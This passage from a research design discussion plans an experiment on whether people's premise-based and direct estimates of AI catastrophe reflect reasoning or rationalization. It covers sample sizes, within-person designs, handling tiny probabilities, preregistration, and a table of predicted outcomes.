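n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d²

people in each group. For a difference of 0.3 this is about 175. The three groups in the fourth session would need 525 people, and more at the start, since some will drop out before the later sessions.

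Whether 0.3 standard deviations is a small effect depends on what the experimenter measures. People's estimates of AI catastrophe differ enormously, so 0.3 standard deviations of the estimates could be a large change for one person. Changes within each person vary less. If implied estimates typically change by a factor of 2 between sessions, the standard deviation of those changes is about 0.69 in natural logarithms, and 0.3 of that is 0.21. A push that raises direct estimates by half adds 0.41 on the same scale, so a study of this size could detect a shift in implied estimates about half as large. Comparing the last answer with the average of two earlier ones would remove some of the noise and reduce the number of people needed to about 131 per group.

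The reconciliation step needs more people. Only half of each group sees the gap, which leaves about 87 people who got the random push to compare with about 87 who got no push. That is enough to detect a difference of about 0.42 standard deviations or larger. The experimenter should either treat the effect of the push before people see the gap as the main result or recruit twice as many people.

Several hundred members of the public are easy to recruit, but experts on AI risk are scarce. If Field's 111 experts were split into two groups, the study could reliably detect only differences of about 0.53 standard deviations or more. With the 277 experts who answered LEAP's question about mathematics, the smallest reliably detectable difference would still be about 0.34 standard deviations. A null result from 30 experts would be very weak evidence about how experts reason.

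Within-person designs make better use of the experts. Each expert could assess several outcomes, such as an AI catastrophe by 2050, an engineered pandemic and a nuclear war, and receive a push on a randomly chosen half of them. If an expert's responses to pushed and unpushed questions have a correlation of 0.5, about 87 people would be enough to detect a difference of 0.3, instead of 350 split between two groups. The experimenter shouldn't show experts any gaps until the end, since an expert who has seen one will probably start multiplying the premises' probabilities. This design also tests whether Bruno fits premises to conclusions in general or only when the topic is AI, so the researcher should look at each topic separately before averaging them.

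The Forecasting Research Institute's *adversarial-collab*, which contains the conditional forecasts from the eight-week debate between skeptics and concerned participants, can help with planning. The same person's estimate of extinction sometimes differs from one question to the next, both because participants changed their minds during the project and because direct estimates are noisy. The differences would therefore give a rough upper limit on that noise.

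### Very small probabilities

Logarithms make small probabilities difficult to handle. An answer of 0% has no logarithm, and someone who writes 0.01% may mean only "very unlikely". This happened with one of the superforecasters. The original data listed their answer to several questions as 0.01%, but Carlsmith read the accompanying review and replaced these figures with answers such as "Less than .5%". 0.5% is 50 times 0.01%, a difference of 3.9 in logarithms, which is almost three times the gap that Ines had to close.

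An experimenter could ask for small probabilities as "1 in how many?" and let people answer with a range or an upper limit. Asking whether catastrophe is more or less likely than familiar rare events with known frequencies also helps. Replacing every zero with an arbitrary small number is risky because the choice of number determines the size of the gap. If the result changes when zeros become 0.1% instead of 0.001%, the study hasn't measured those people's beliefs well enough to use them.

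Small gaps are a related problem. If Ines's premises had implied 3.3%, she could have closed the gap by rounding, and the share for each side would have been meaningless. The experimenter should work from group averages, as with the premise response, and set a minimum gap in advance.

### What to settle before collecting answers

These choices give a researcher many ways to get the result she expects, so she should preregister the study by publishing its plan before collecting data. The plan should state the scale, the minimum gap, the treatment of zeros and upper limits, the rules for excluding people, and the main comparison. It should also state what to do when a participant interprets a question in two ways. One superforecaster gave separate forecasts for two definitions of a term in the first premise, and Carlsmith averaged them. That was sensible, but it would be better to decide on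 the method beforehand.

Related research shows why sample size and planning matter. In a 1983 experiment, students wrote essays supporting a campus alcohol ban, and those who wrote voluntarily changed their attitudes more than those who felt forced. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Multilab Replication Challenges Long-held Theories on Cognitive Dissonance*, Vaidis, Sleegers and colleagues repeated the experiment in many laboratories, and their results challenge the standard explanation. McGuire's studies and their successors belong to the same tradition, so a new study should test the Socratic effect again rather than assume its size.

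The plan should also include a table of predictions like the one below. "Yes" means that an account predicts the result, "No" that it predicts something else, "Maybe" that it can accommodate the result, and "Partly" that it explains part of a mixed result. Except where noted, the entries apply only if the pushes changed what they were meant to change. Only repeated tests of the same people can show whether a group's mixed result comes from individuals whose own results are mixed.

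| Result | Forward inference | Rational backward inference | Rationalization | Disposition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence about one premise changes the direct estimate by the amount the equation predicts | Yes | Maybe | No | No |
| Premises follow a random push on the direct estimate, while answers on other subjects stay the same | No | No | Yes | No |
| Premises close more of the gap than noise predicts, and people had already recorded good evidence for their direct estimates | No | Yes | Maybe | No |
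| Premises close more of the gap than noise predicts, and people had recorded no such evidence | No | Maybe | Yes | No |
| The direct estimate closes more of the gap than noise predicts | Yes | Maybe | No | Maybe |
| People accept evidence about one premise, then change others to keep the total, after saying they wouldn't | No | Maybe | Yes | No |
| The direct estimate ignores evidence about a premise, and the premises ignore the random push | No | No | No | Yes |
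| After the random push, answers about AI, pandemics and nuclear war all become gloomier | No | No | Maybe | Yes |
| Mixed: the direct estimate follows evidence about a premise, and premises follow the random push | Partly | No | Partly | No |
| Mixed: the direct estimate follows evidence about a premise, and premises give way only where people had recorded good evidence | Partly | Partly | No | No |
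| Undecided: each side closes the share that noise predicts | Maybe | Maybe | Maybe | Maybe |
| Undecided: the gap shrinks equally whether or not people see it | Maybe | Maybe | Maybe | Maybe |
| Undecided: the random push doesn't change the direct estimate, and the premises stay the same | Maybe | Maybe | Maybe | Maybe |
| Undecided: the implied and direct estimates agree from the start | Maybe | Maybe | Maybe | Maybe |
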